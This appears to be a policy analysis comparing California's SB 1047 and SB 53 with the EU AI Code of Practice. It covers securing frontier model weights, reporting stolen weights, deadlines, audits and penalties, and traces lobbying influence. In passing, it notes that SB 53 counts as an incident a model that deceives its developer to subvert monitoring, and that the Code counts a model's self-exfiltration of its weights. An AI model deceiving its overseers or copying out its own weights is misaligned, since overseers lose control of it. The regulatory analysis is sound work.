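SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. Its clause on securing weights covers only "unreleased model weights", so a company no longer has to describe how it protects a model's weights once it publishes them. No one requested this limit in the letters that legislative staff quoted.

Publishing weights also counts as deployment under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying. A large frontier developer must therefore publish a transparency report with the weights, including summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Its framework must also describe how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. But the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A company complies if its own framework permits publication and it has described the risks honestly.

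The law also avoids most of SB 1047's difficulties over modified copies. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or plans to use in training, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and retrains it with little computing power seems to remain outside the law. Neither the original developer nor anyone else becomes responsible for securing the start-up's version.

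### The Code's two limits

The Code's security commitment, as written by Samwald and colleagues, applies to a model until its developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can already download, so a model that equals the best downloadable one is not exempt.

The exemption exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. It is hard to apply because the commitment does not specify how to compare two models. Suppose a downloadable model is better at programming and mathematics, while a company's private model is better at planning experiments with viruses. The company could argue that its model is inferior overall. The AI Office could reply that, under the Code, commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose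 of controlling systemic risk, and that the private model is better at the most dangerous skill.

The exemption also grows whenever another developer publishes a stronger model, because every signatory may then stop applying the Code's protections to its own weaker private models. Signatories still have commercial reasons to guard those models, and the AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

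It is unclear which providers, if any, asked for either limit. The anonymous paper in the German lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, called for protections that reflect differences in risk between assets. This is compatible with the exemption, but the paper does not mention downloadable models. The first draft, in November 2024, already limited its protections to unreleased weights, before participants had commented on any draft. But providers had met the chairs in October, under Chatham House rules.

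Despite both limits, Meta did not sign, citing the effect on innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Mistral, which has also released open models, did sign.

### One developer, two models

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has signed the Code and trains two models. It spends $150 million and 2 × 10^26 operations on the first, and will publish the weights under a standard licence. It spends $400 million and 6 × 10^26 operations on the second, which is stronger and which customers can use only through the company's service. Both models exceed the thresholds of all three texts, and at first both are better than any model available for download.

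The company has the same security duties for both models until it publishes the weaker one. The table shows what would apply afterwards, treating SB 1047 as if Newsom had signed it.

| Text | Published model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Protect, and be able to shut down, only the copies the company controls | Protect, and be able to shut down, every copy the company controls |
| SB 53 | No practices to describe for these weights | Describe and follow security practices, though possibly only until the commercial launch |
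| The Code | No further security protections | Protections that meet the company's security goal |

Under SB 1047, a company that published a model's weights but also ran the model for paying customers would have had to protect its own copies, because it still controlled them, even though anyone could download the same weights. This protection would have been pointless against theft, and because the bill required only "reasonable" protections, the company could probably have done very little. Protection would still have been useful against tampering, since an intruder who secretly altered the copy on the company's servers, or the file on its download page, could harm everyone who relied on it. SB 53's weight clause and the Code's security commitment both stop applying to a model once its weights are public.

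The rules for releasing the model also differ. SB 1047 would have barred the company from publishing the weaker model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Code requires the company to judge the systemic risk acceptable before putting the model on the market, and to justify that judgment to the AI Office. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework and publish its transparency report.

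A year later, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that is better than the company's private one in every respect. The company's duties to secure its private model stay the same under SB 1047 and SB 53 but end under the Code. If the company also has an older private model that is weaker than the one it published, its duty to secure that model under the Code ended on the day of publication.

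### Whether the limits weakened security

On one reading, these limits removed only duties that nobody could meet. Nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it, and guarding the remaining copies against theft protects nothing. If the passed bill had kept the February definition of "full shutdown", no developer could lawfully have published a covered model, however harmless, because legislators had by then removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. A legislature that wants to ban open release should do so explicitly, after debating its benefits for research and competition, rather than through a definition.

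The opposite reading is that if a model is dangerous enough that its developer must be able to shut it down, the inability to shut down published copies is an argument against publishing it. The blogger thezvi made this point about the June exemption in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He thought the exemption matched what the bill had always meant, but wrote that it gave open-weight models a free exception that undermined the bill's safety purpose. A developer could face penalties for poor security if its weights were stolen, but would have no security duty left to break if it published them.

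The effect of exempting public models from some duties depends on what else a text requires at release. SB 1047 kept a test that could have stopped a company from publishing a dangerous model, so limiting the shutdown duty did little to weaken the bill. The Code keeps a weaker version of that test, in which the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office reviews it. SB 53 leaves the judgement almost entirely to the company. Its limit of the security duty to "unreleased" models is harmless in itself, since no one can secure public weights, but a company can end that duty by publishing, and the law sets no standard for when it may do so.

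The Code's exemption for weaker private models is different, because companies can protect those models and the exemption lets them stop doing so. If the downloadable model is better at every dangerous task, theft of the private model adds little to the risk of a catastrophe. But if the comparison rests on average performance, the exemption could leave a private model unprotected even though it is unusually good at one dangerous task. Requiring companies to compare the models separately for each systemic risk would have closed that gap with little extra work, because signatories already have to assess those risks one by one.

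## Deadlines and definitions for reporting stolen weights

Under the Code, a company may stop protecting a private model once someone publishes a better one, but the reporting commitment has no matching exemption. A signatory could therefore have to report the theft of a model it no longer had to protect. SB 1047 and SB 53 also require reporting, and each text defines a reportable theft differently.

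| Text | When a theft of weights is reportable | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | If it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Always | 15 days | Attorney General |
| SB 53 as signed | If it "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| The Code, final text | Always, on the more natural reading | Five days | AI Office |

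### Risk as the trigger in SB 1047

The final text of SB 1047 counted theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape of weights as safety incidents if they raised the risk of a critical harm. The sale of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have met this test. Unauthorised access by an employee who opened a folder of weights but copied nothing probably would not have. The 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so a company could not gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

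In April, CalChamber (2024) had made two complaints about incident reporting, neither of which concerned stolen weights. The first was that the bill did not define "unsafe", although its definition of an incident then included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". Legislators later removed the word, but a company would still have had to judge whether the risk had demonstrably risen, so this request was partly adopted. CalChamber also warned that developers of open models would have to monitor everything that others did with them. The passed bill limited reports to incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives that the developer controlled. This excluded downloaded copies, so the second request counts as adopted.

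The trade groups' later campaign focused on other issues. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members to vote no in August, the California Chamber of Commerce did not object to the deadline or the incident definition. It did object that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. Narrowing that term would have reduced the number of reportable thefts, but phishing already counted only if it contributed to mass casualties or comparable damage.

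### Anthropic's request for 15 days

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It argued from its experience of deploying models that a 72-hour deadline was "more likely to distract people trying to respond" than to help. Legislators kept the 72 hours. On 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the amendments had not addressed "overly short notice periods for incident reporting", though it expected the burden to be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

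Anthropic's reason is a good one if the report has to explain the theft. In the first three days, a security team has to find out which accounts the intruder used, whether the intruder still has access, and how many copies were taken. The same people would have to supply the facts for a report. But SB 1047 required developers only to report the incident and did not specify what the report should contain, so a few sentences might have been enough. Deciding whether the theft had raised the risk of a critical harm would have been harder, and lawyers and the staff who test models would have done part of that work.

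Fast reporting also has some value, because a thief can run a model as soon as it is copied. It is less clear how much the state could have done with an early report. The reporting clause didn't assign the Attorney General any particular task after receiving one, and a state prosecutor's office is not an obvious choice to lead the pursuit of a foreign intelligence service.

SB 53 later adopted the same 15-day deadline. It was already in the version of 8 July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and it remained in the signed law. Anthropic had sent a copy of its 2024 letter, with the request and the reason for it, to Wiener, the author of both bills. That makes influence plausible, but the letter is the only documentary link. The deadline could also have come from elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act, which already used 15 days as its general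 limit for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. Assembly staff named the Act among SB 53's inspirations, though in a passage about which developers the bill should cover.

The California working group is a less likely source of the 15-day deadline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced the reporting system to the group's advice to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, but the passage it quoted contains no deadline. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee also printed, Anthropic listed the 15-day rule among the bill's requirements but did not claim to have proposed it. It is therefore unclear whether the 2024 request influenced the 2025 law.

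### Injury as the trigger in SB 53

The July version of SB 53 treated any unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The signed law, as reproduced by AGORA, uses the same words but adds the condition "that results in death or bodily injury". Legislators added this condition sometime between the committee's hearing on 16 July and the last amendments on 5 September.

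The narrower incident definition has a better documented connection to lobbying than the deadline does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, but did not identify the opponents who had asked for it, and the letters it printed do not contain the request. The governor's office, which helped negotiate the final amendments, may also have influenced the definition. Anthropic's 2024 request concerned only the length of the deadline.

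For stolen weights, the injury condition matters far more than the deadline. If a developer discovers that a foreign state has copied its best model, it does not have to report the theft to California under this category until the theft leads to an injury. Even then, the developer would first have to learn that the injury came from its stolen model, which the thief has good reason to hide.

The threshold also treats injuries and financial losses differently. A theft of weights is reportable if it causes even one minor injury, but a thief could use the model to steal $900 million without triggering a report. Financial losses count only under a separate category, harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than $1 billion in property damage if nobody dies or suffers serious injury.

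The July wording was open to the reasonable objection that it covered every unauthorised access, however trivial, so a mistake in an employee's permissions could have required a report to the Attorney General. Legislators could have dealt with that by requiring an increased risk, as SB 1047 had done. They did so in another part of the same definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If nobody was hurt, a developer could therefore have to report a model that deceived its monitors and copied out its own weights, but not a human spy who took the same file.

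The injury condition also undermines the rule for emergencies. In July, when every theft of weights counted as an incident, the committee proposed that developers should alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident presented an imminent threat. The signed law requires disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, the law counts a theft as such an incident only after it has injured someone, so the emergency rule applies only if a stolen model that has already hurt one person threatens others. Committee staff had described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes, but the signed definition largely prevents that for thefts by people.

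SB 53's reporting duty covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Smaller companies must therefore report a theft of weights that injures someone, even though the law's clause on weight security does not apply to them.

CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted a more flexible deadline. They wrote in a letter of 12 July, and again in September, that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The signed law keeps the deadline but partly meets their request by letting a developer file an amended report when it learns more. The committee's summary of the July version does not include this provision. The initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so a company can usually file it before finishing its investigation. A developer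 may instead follow a federal reporting rule if the Office of Emergency Services has designated that rule as substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Five days under the Code

The final Code sets its reporting deadlines by type of incident. According to Samwald and colleagues, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A theft of weights, as a cybersecurity breach, has a shorter deadline than a death. The drafters did not explain this order, but it makes sense if the purpose is to let authorities act, since a stolen model can go on causing harm.

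The five-day category includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the glossary defines as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing or transferring weights or associated assets from secure storage. The glossary also says that anything listed after "including" is part of the minimum a term covers. Every exfiltration therefore counts as a serious breach, and a signatory cannot avoid reporting a theft by arguing that it was minor. Unlike SB 53's definition, the Code's does not mention altering weights, but an attacker would normally need access to the weights to tamper with a model, and the Code's definition covers that access.

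The Code leaves some doubt about whether its deadlines cover a theft that has not caused harm. They all apply to "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that such a theft is only a "near miss", the Code's term for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. The better reply is that this reading would leave the words about exfiltration with almost no effect and would work against the Code's aim of controlling systemic risk. The Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

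The Code requires much more information than SB 53, and sooner. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. Signatories provide this to the best of their knowledge and record what they do not yet know. They must then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Anthropic's worry about distracting incident responders applies more strongly here than it did to SB 1047's bare duty to report, even though the Code allows two more days and makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances".

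Requests about these rules are difficult to trace because providers could raise the deadlines in their confidential workshops with the chairs. The drafts are also uncertain evidence. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that the chairs might not yet have dealt with passages they had left unchanged. The tighter reporting commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* show that the chairs gave reporting more weight in March 2025, but not who had wanted them to.

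### Who sees the reports

A report of stolen weights can help other thieves if it reveals which defence failed. SB 1047 would have exempted safety protocols and audit reports from California's Public Records Act, but its summary of exemptions did not list incident reports. The state might still have withheld those reports under the Act's general exceptions.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies.

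The three trade associations had asked for "ironclad safeguards" for the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the same office, not for incident reports. The need-to-know rule that protects those summaries does not clearly cover a report about the theft of a commercial model. Asking for the same safeguards for incident reports would have been at least as sensible, because those reports may describe a weakness that the company has not yet repaired.

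The Code relies on Article 78 of the AI Act, which binds the AI Office, for confidentiality. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53's section on incident reports has no such assurance, though a company that fears a lawsuit after a theft would obviously want one.

### A theft discovered on day 3

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a private frontier model on day 0. The developer has signed the Code and offers the model in both California and the EU. Its security team discovers the copying on day 3. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the stolen model to cause harm.

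If SB 1047 had become law, the company would have had to report the theft to the Attorney General by day 6, but only if the theft had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The main evidence would have been the company's own tests of the model. If an alert to the security team on day 1 had already supported a reasonable belief that such a theft had occurred, the deadline would have been day 4.

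SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of model weights alone. If the company discovers that someone has used the stolen model to injure a person, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to others, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that never connects the injury to its model does not have to report it.

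Under the Code, the first report is due by day 8. The company writes that it knows of no victims and describes, as far as it can, how the intruder got in. It sends its first update within four weeks of that report. In this example, the AI Office would learn of the theft more than a month before California, and might be the only authority the company ever told.

New York chose a deadline much closer to SB 1047's. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours from becoming aware of a critical incident, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the example, the report would be due on day 6 if the theft met New York's definition. The committee's comparison does not cover what companies asked for in New York, but Anthropic's 2024 objection to 72 hours would apply there too. A developer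 active in both states would have to organise its reporting around the shorter deadline, so California's extra days would save it little work on any incident that both laws cover.

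## Audits, penalties and the deletion of weights

Incident reports reach the authorities only after something has gone wrong. Outside audits can find weak security earlier, and penalties give companies a reason to fix it. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, with penalties that grew with the cost of the model. SB 53 had a weaker audit requirement that would have taken effect later, but legislators dropped it shortly before they passed the bill. The Code asks for outside security reviews "as appropriate" and leaves penalties to the AI Act.

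| Version | Outside check | Largest civil penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 16 April 2024 | Third-party audits "as appropriate"; optional certification | 10% of development cost, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | The same |
| SB 1047 as passed | Annual audit, from 2026 | 10% or 30% of computing cost, only after harm or imminent risk |
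| SB 53, July 2025 | Independent audits, from 2030 | $10 million |
| SB 53 as signed | None required | $1 million per violation |

### The Frontier Model Division

Wiener's original bill placed the Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen covered models, in California's Department of Technology, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024).

The division would have worked mainly from documents. Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024, a company would have had to send it a copy of the safety and security protocol and an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The division would have reviewed these certificates, published a summary of its findings, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, written guidance and standards, and could have charged fees to cover its costs.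 When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the division's duties in June, it did not include inspecting a company's systems. The division would have had no direct way to check an executive's certification that the weights were well protected.

Outside checks were largely voluntary in April. The division would have accredited private organisations for three years at a time, and a company could have asked one of them to certify that it followed the division's standards. In June the committee made these checks compulsory from 2028. A developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model or using it commercially. The committee also put the division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia.

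The committee insisted that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was strictly true, because private auditors would have issued the certificates. But a company could not have released its model without one, so in practice the certificate would have differed little from a licence.

In its July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the division. It argued that the state would not need an office to write standards if it stopped prescribing the content of protocols. It also considered the division's mandate broad yet vague, and wrote that many people reasonably feared an office that might harm start-ups and independent developers, depending on "its opinions or political agenda". Anthropic instead wanted the Government Operations Agency, which by then housed the division, to have only the power to raise the thresholds for covered models, so that the bill applied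 to fewer of them.

Legislators abolished the division in August and transferred work to that agency, but gave it many more duties than Anthropic had proposed. The agency would have updated the computing thresholds, up or down, issued guidance on preventing critical harms, and written binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, enlarged to nine members, would have had to approve all of this. One seat would have gone to an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

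### The annual audit

The bill as passed no longer made an auditor's certificate a condition of release, but it brought the audits forward by two years. The California Legislature's final text would have required a developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's main duties, including the security duty.

Suppose a company's protocol lets only forty employees copy the weights, and an auditor finds from the access records that the accounts of six former contractors still work. The audit report would have had to record this as non-compliance, along with any recommendations. The company would have had to publish the report, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. It would not have had to follow the recommendations, but if an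 intruder later used one of those accounts, a report that the company had ignored would have been strong evidence against it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still had a concern about this arrangement when he wrote to Newsom on 21 August. He pointed out that the agency's guidance to companies was not binding, but its rules for auditors were. Since every developer had to commission an audit, the agency might have been able to impose its views on companies indirectly by telling auditors what to look for. As best he could tell, this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm, but he found the wording ambiguous. He thought good implementation could produce clear standards and a well-functioning market for audits, while poor implementation could distract auditors from the core of the bill.

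The concern applies especially to weight security. The bill required "reasonable" protections without listing any, so the auditor would have been the first outsider to decide what was reasonable, and the agency's rules could have influenced that decision. However, the bill said those rules were meant to ensure "the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". That purpose would hardly cover a rule that every company must use a certain kind of encryption, but it might cover a rule that auditors must stage an attack on a company's defences, and companies would then prepare for the test. Without common rules, though, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same defences, which would be no more predictable for the companies.

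The agency had until 1 January 2027 to write its audit rules, so there might have been no state rules for the first year. Until then, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not define. Two cross-references in the audit provisions seem to be wrong. The bill referred auditors to the agency's regulations on computing thresholds instead of its regulations on audits, and one of the penalties for auditors cited the developer's duty to publish the report instead of the ban on false statements by auditors. A court would probably have treated both as clerical errors. Auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules would have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a series of related violations.

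### Penalties tied to harm

Before the August amendments, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for a violation whether or not it had hurt anyone. The maximum was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. In principle, a company could have owed millions of dollars for leaving its weights badly protected, even if nobody had tried to steal them.

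The passed bill kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of the computing power used in training. It also limited the penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or "theft or misappropriation of property", or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for a limit of this kind in July, and on 21 August it acknowledged that legislators had substantially narrowed enforcement before harm, so it probably influenced this change.

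The word "theft" may have made the condition less of an obstacle in security cases than elsewhere. If poor security allowed a spy to copy the weights, one could argue that the violation had caused a theft of the developer's own property. The bill specified that bodily harm had to be to "another human" but did not say whose property had to be stolen. On that reading, the state could have penalised the developer before the thief used the weights. The drafters were probably thinking of crimes that people or models commit with a covered model's help. A developer would have replied that a law should not punish it for its own loss, but no court had to settle the question.

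The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction without having to show harm. Amodei described this power as a remaining "vector for overreach". It was arguably the bill's most useful power for weight security, because a penalty after a theft does not bring the weights back, whereas an order to close the six contractors' accounts might prevent the theft at almost no cost to the company. The danger of overreach was greater where the violation was less clear, for instance if the state argued that a company with three layers of security needed four.

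### Deleting weights and "full securing"

Earlier versions of SB 1047 let a court order a company to delete a covered model and its weights. The 16 April text allowed this only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety, and the Assembly committee's June analysis described the remedy in the same way. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still listed deletion among the orders a court could make, along with modification and full shutdown. On 23 July, Anthropic asked legislators to replace the remedy. It does not appear in the 22 August version in the California Legislature's records, so legislators almost certainly removed it on 19 August.

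Anthropic called deletion "an extreme remedy" because it could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create. Under its alternative, "full securing", a developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those to a high standard. The model would then have no customers, and presumably very few people could access it.

The proposal makes particular sense after a theft. Deleting the developer's copies would punish the developer and leave the thief with the only working copy. It would also make the stolen model harder to study. Researchers who still have the weights can test what the model could help a criminal do, look for signs of its use in an attack and develop defences.

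The case for deletion is stronger if nobody has stolen the model yet and the model itself is the danger. A stored copy can still leak, and the company has a financial interest in using it again. Full securing also requires someone to check, year after year, that the number of copies is minimal and that the vault meets the standard. Anthropic proposed full securing in the same letter that asked legislators to abolish the only office the bill had created for oversight. An outside auditor could have done the checking, but the letter did not provide for one. Deletion is not simple to verify either, since a company may have forgotten some backups, but it has to be verified only once.

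Legislators removed the reference to deletion but did not adopt full securing, the defined alternative Anthropic had requested. The passed bill let a court grant injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge might still have ordered deletion or full securing. The passed bill also lacked the earlier condition that a court could order deletion only after harm or in the face of imminent risk. However, judges are generally reluctant to order the destruction of valuable property when a milder order would do, and the removal of the word "deletion" would have given a company's lawyers a further argument against it.

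### SB 53 without audits

The version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee approved in July 2025 required independent audits starting in 2030, four years after most of the law was due to take effect. Legislators removed the audit requirement in the final amendments, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

The opponents' influence as a group is well documented, but it is unclear which of them asked for the audits to be removed. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet commented on the bill after the audits had been removed, and the printed extracts of their letter do not mention audits. Anthropic's letter of support does not mention them either.

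Two provisions on outside checking remain in the law. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations, and its transparency reports must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. If a company's framework limits access to the weights to forty people but six former contractors can still open them, the state will learn of it only if the company or an employee discloses it or a theft reveals it.

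Anthropic described SB 53's disclosure rules as "trust but verify", but without an auditor there is little verification. A year earlier, Amodei had warned Newsom that transparency alone could allow companies to "declare very weak safety and security practices" while facing only public disapproval. He also wanted harder incentives and suggested stronger liability, private regulators or the regulation of insurance, none of which SB 53 includes.

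### A tenfold cut in the penalty

In the same round of changes, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also replaced tiered penalties with a single cap, below which the amount depends on the severity of the violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The committee called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations.

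SB 53's penalties are easier to impose than SB 1047's would have been, because they do not depend on harm. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its own security commitments before anyone steals the model.

After the cut, the three associations still objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although $1 million is the maximum and a court would have to consider how serious the error was.

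| Request by the three associations | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate penalties | Lower cap, with the amount depending on severity | Partly adopted |
| At least 60 days to correct a violation | No such period | Not adopted |
| Enforcement only for material failures | Also covers missing documents and unreported incidents | Not adopted |

The request for time to correct a violation makes sense for documents. If a company publishes the justification for a change to its framework a month late, the public loses little. The request makes less sense for security, because a company could ignore its own access rules for a year, restore them within 60 days of hearing from the Attorney General and pay nothing, even if someone had copied the weights in the meantime. Legislators could have granted the period for late paperwork but not for breaches of security commitments, but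 neither the associations' printed letter nor the committee's analysis discusses that compromise.

The committee's account of enforcement under SB 53 mentions only civil penalties, not court orders to secure, shut down or delete a model, so "full securing" did not return in 2025 even as an option.

### Outside review under the Code

The first draft of the Code only suggested outside security checks, the December 2024 draft made some of them compulsory, and the final version requires them "as appropriate". A company that considers an outside review unnecessary has to persuade the AI Office, which sees the company's model report but not normally its servers.

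*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German lobby register, objected to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, partly for security and confidentiality reasons. It recommended methods that need no such access, including external research, bug bounties and responsible disclosure arrangements for flaws.

These evaluators would have tested what a model can do, not whether anyone can steal it. A security reviewer can examine access records, key storage and building entrances, or stage a break-in, without using the model. The objection about access is therefore weaker against security reviews than against model evaluations, but the objection about confidentiality is stronger, because a list of weaknesses in a company's defences would help a thief. SB 1047 and the Code both dealt with this by keeping the full reports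 confidential.

The filer also wanted to remove six-monthly reports on whether companies were following their commitments and whether their measures were adequate. It argued that these would divert safety engineers to "redundant documentation" and proposed updates only when a model's risk changed substantially. The final text partly adopted the request, keeping the six-month interval only for a company's most capable models. The filer did not consider that a fixed interval has a security advantage. Staff can leave, software can age and a new data centre can open while a model's risk profile stays the same, and any of these can weaken the protection of its weights.

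The Code is voluntary, so breaking it does not in itself carry a penalty, but a company that does so may be in breach of the AI Act. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A signatory must normally keep protecting the weights of a withdrawn model, because they are still on its computers.

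The maximum penalties differ widely. For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion and a private model that cost $400 million, assuming the whole cost was computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $40 million for a first violation that caused harm and $120 million for a later one. The AI Act allows about $60 million without proof of harm, and SB 53 allows $1 million for each violation. For a company of that size, legal costs and the embarrassment of a published judgment would probably matter more than the SB 53 penalty.

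### Whether companies had changed their position on audits

Opponents of outside checks mainly argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was. Supporters answered, as the Assembly committee had in June 2024, that companies already claimed to have good practices. The committee began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and said they did not believe special corporate structures would change this.

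Both sides had a point, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises or whether those promises are enough. Immature standards make it hard to judge whether the promises are enough, especially for defences against states. They hardly affect checks on whether promises are kept, since an auditor can count the people with access to a file without a theory of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 required both kinds of check. Auditors of SB 53's frameworks would mostly have checked whether companies followed them, since the law sets no standard for their content, so immature standards do little to justify removing the audit requirement.

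Anthropic's letters did not oppose audits outright. Its July 2024 letter did not ask legislators to remove them, although its proposal to abolish the division would have removed the office that accredited the auditors. In August, Amodei named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable but objected to binding state rules for them. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the audits were removed from it, so it was evidently willing to accept a law without them. OpenAI's earlier position is harder to establish because the company is not on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents of either bill.

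State legislatures considered auditing again in 2026, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly backed the two California bills. This suggests that leading developers had become more willing to support audit legislation publicly, but it is not necessarily a reversal for Anthropic. Support for private auditors who apply flexible standards would fit what Amodei asked for in 2024, whereas support for binding state rules on what auditors must check would be a change, because those rules were the part of SB 1047's audit system that worried him.

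## Arguments that security rules belong at federal level

OpenAI is not on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents, but on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly passed SB 1047, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Kwon objected to the state writing the rules at all and did not ask for changes to any clause. Accepting his argument would mean dropping every clause, including those on security.

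Writing for OpenAI (2024), Kwon considered the harms SB 1047 addressed, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to be matters of national security. The experts on these harms work for federal bodies, including NIST, its AI Safety Institute and the intelligence agencies, and he argued that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute the country's expertise. He also argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would hold back innovation, while a clear federal framework would help the United States compete with China. He left subjects such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres to the states.

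Kwon did not mention model weights or cybersecurity. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may take classified knowledge, but checking whether a company has left old accounts open does not, so his reasoning fits the bill's testing duties best.

Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but, like Anthropic, doubted that it would. He added that, by OpenAI's logic, California would never have passed its data privacy law. He also rejected the warning that companies would leave the state. The bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, he noted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

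Wiener's main charge was mostly fair. Kwon did not object to anything the bill required of developers, though he did object to making the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models responsible for enforcement. But Wiener overstated OpenAI's concessions. He said the company had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable", whereas Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of them.

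### The federal rules of 2024

The day after Kwon's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that SB 1047 was premature and "would duplicate the federal efforts", without identifying those efforts. The bill's cybersecurity clause did not duplicate any federal duty to protect model weights, because none existed.

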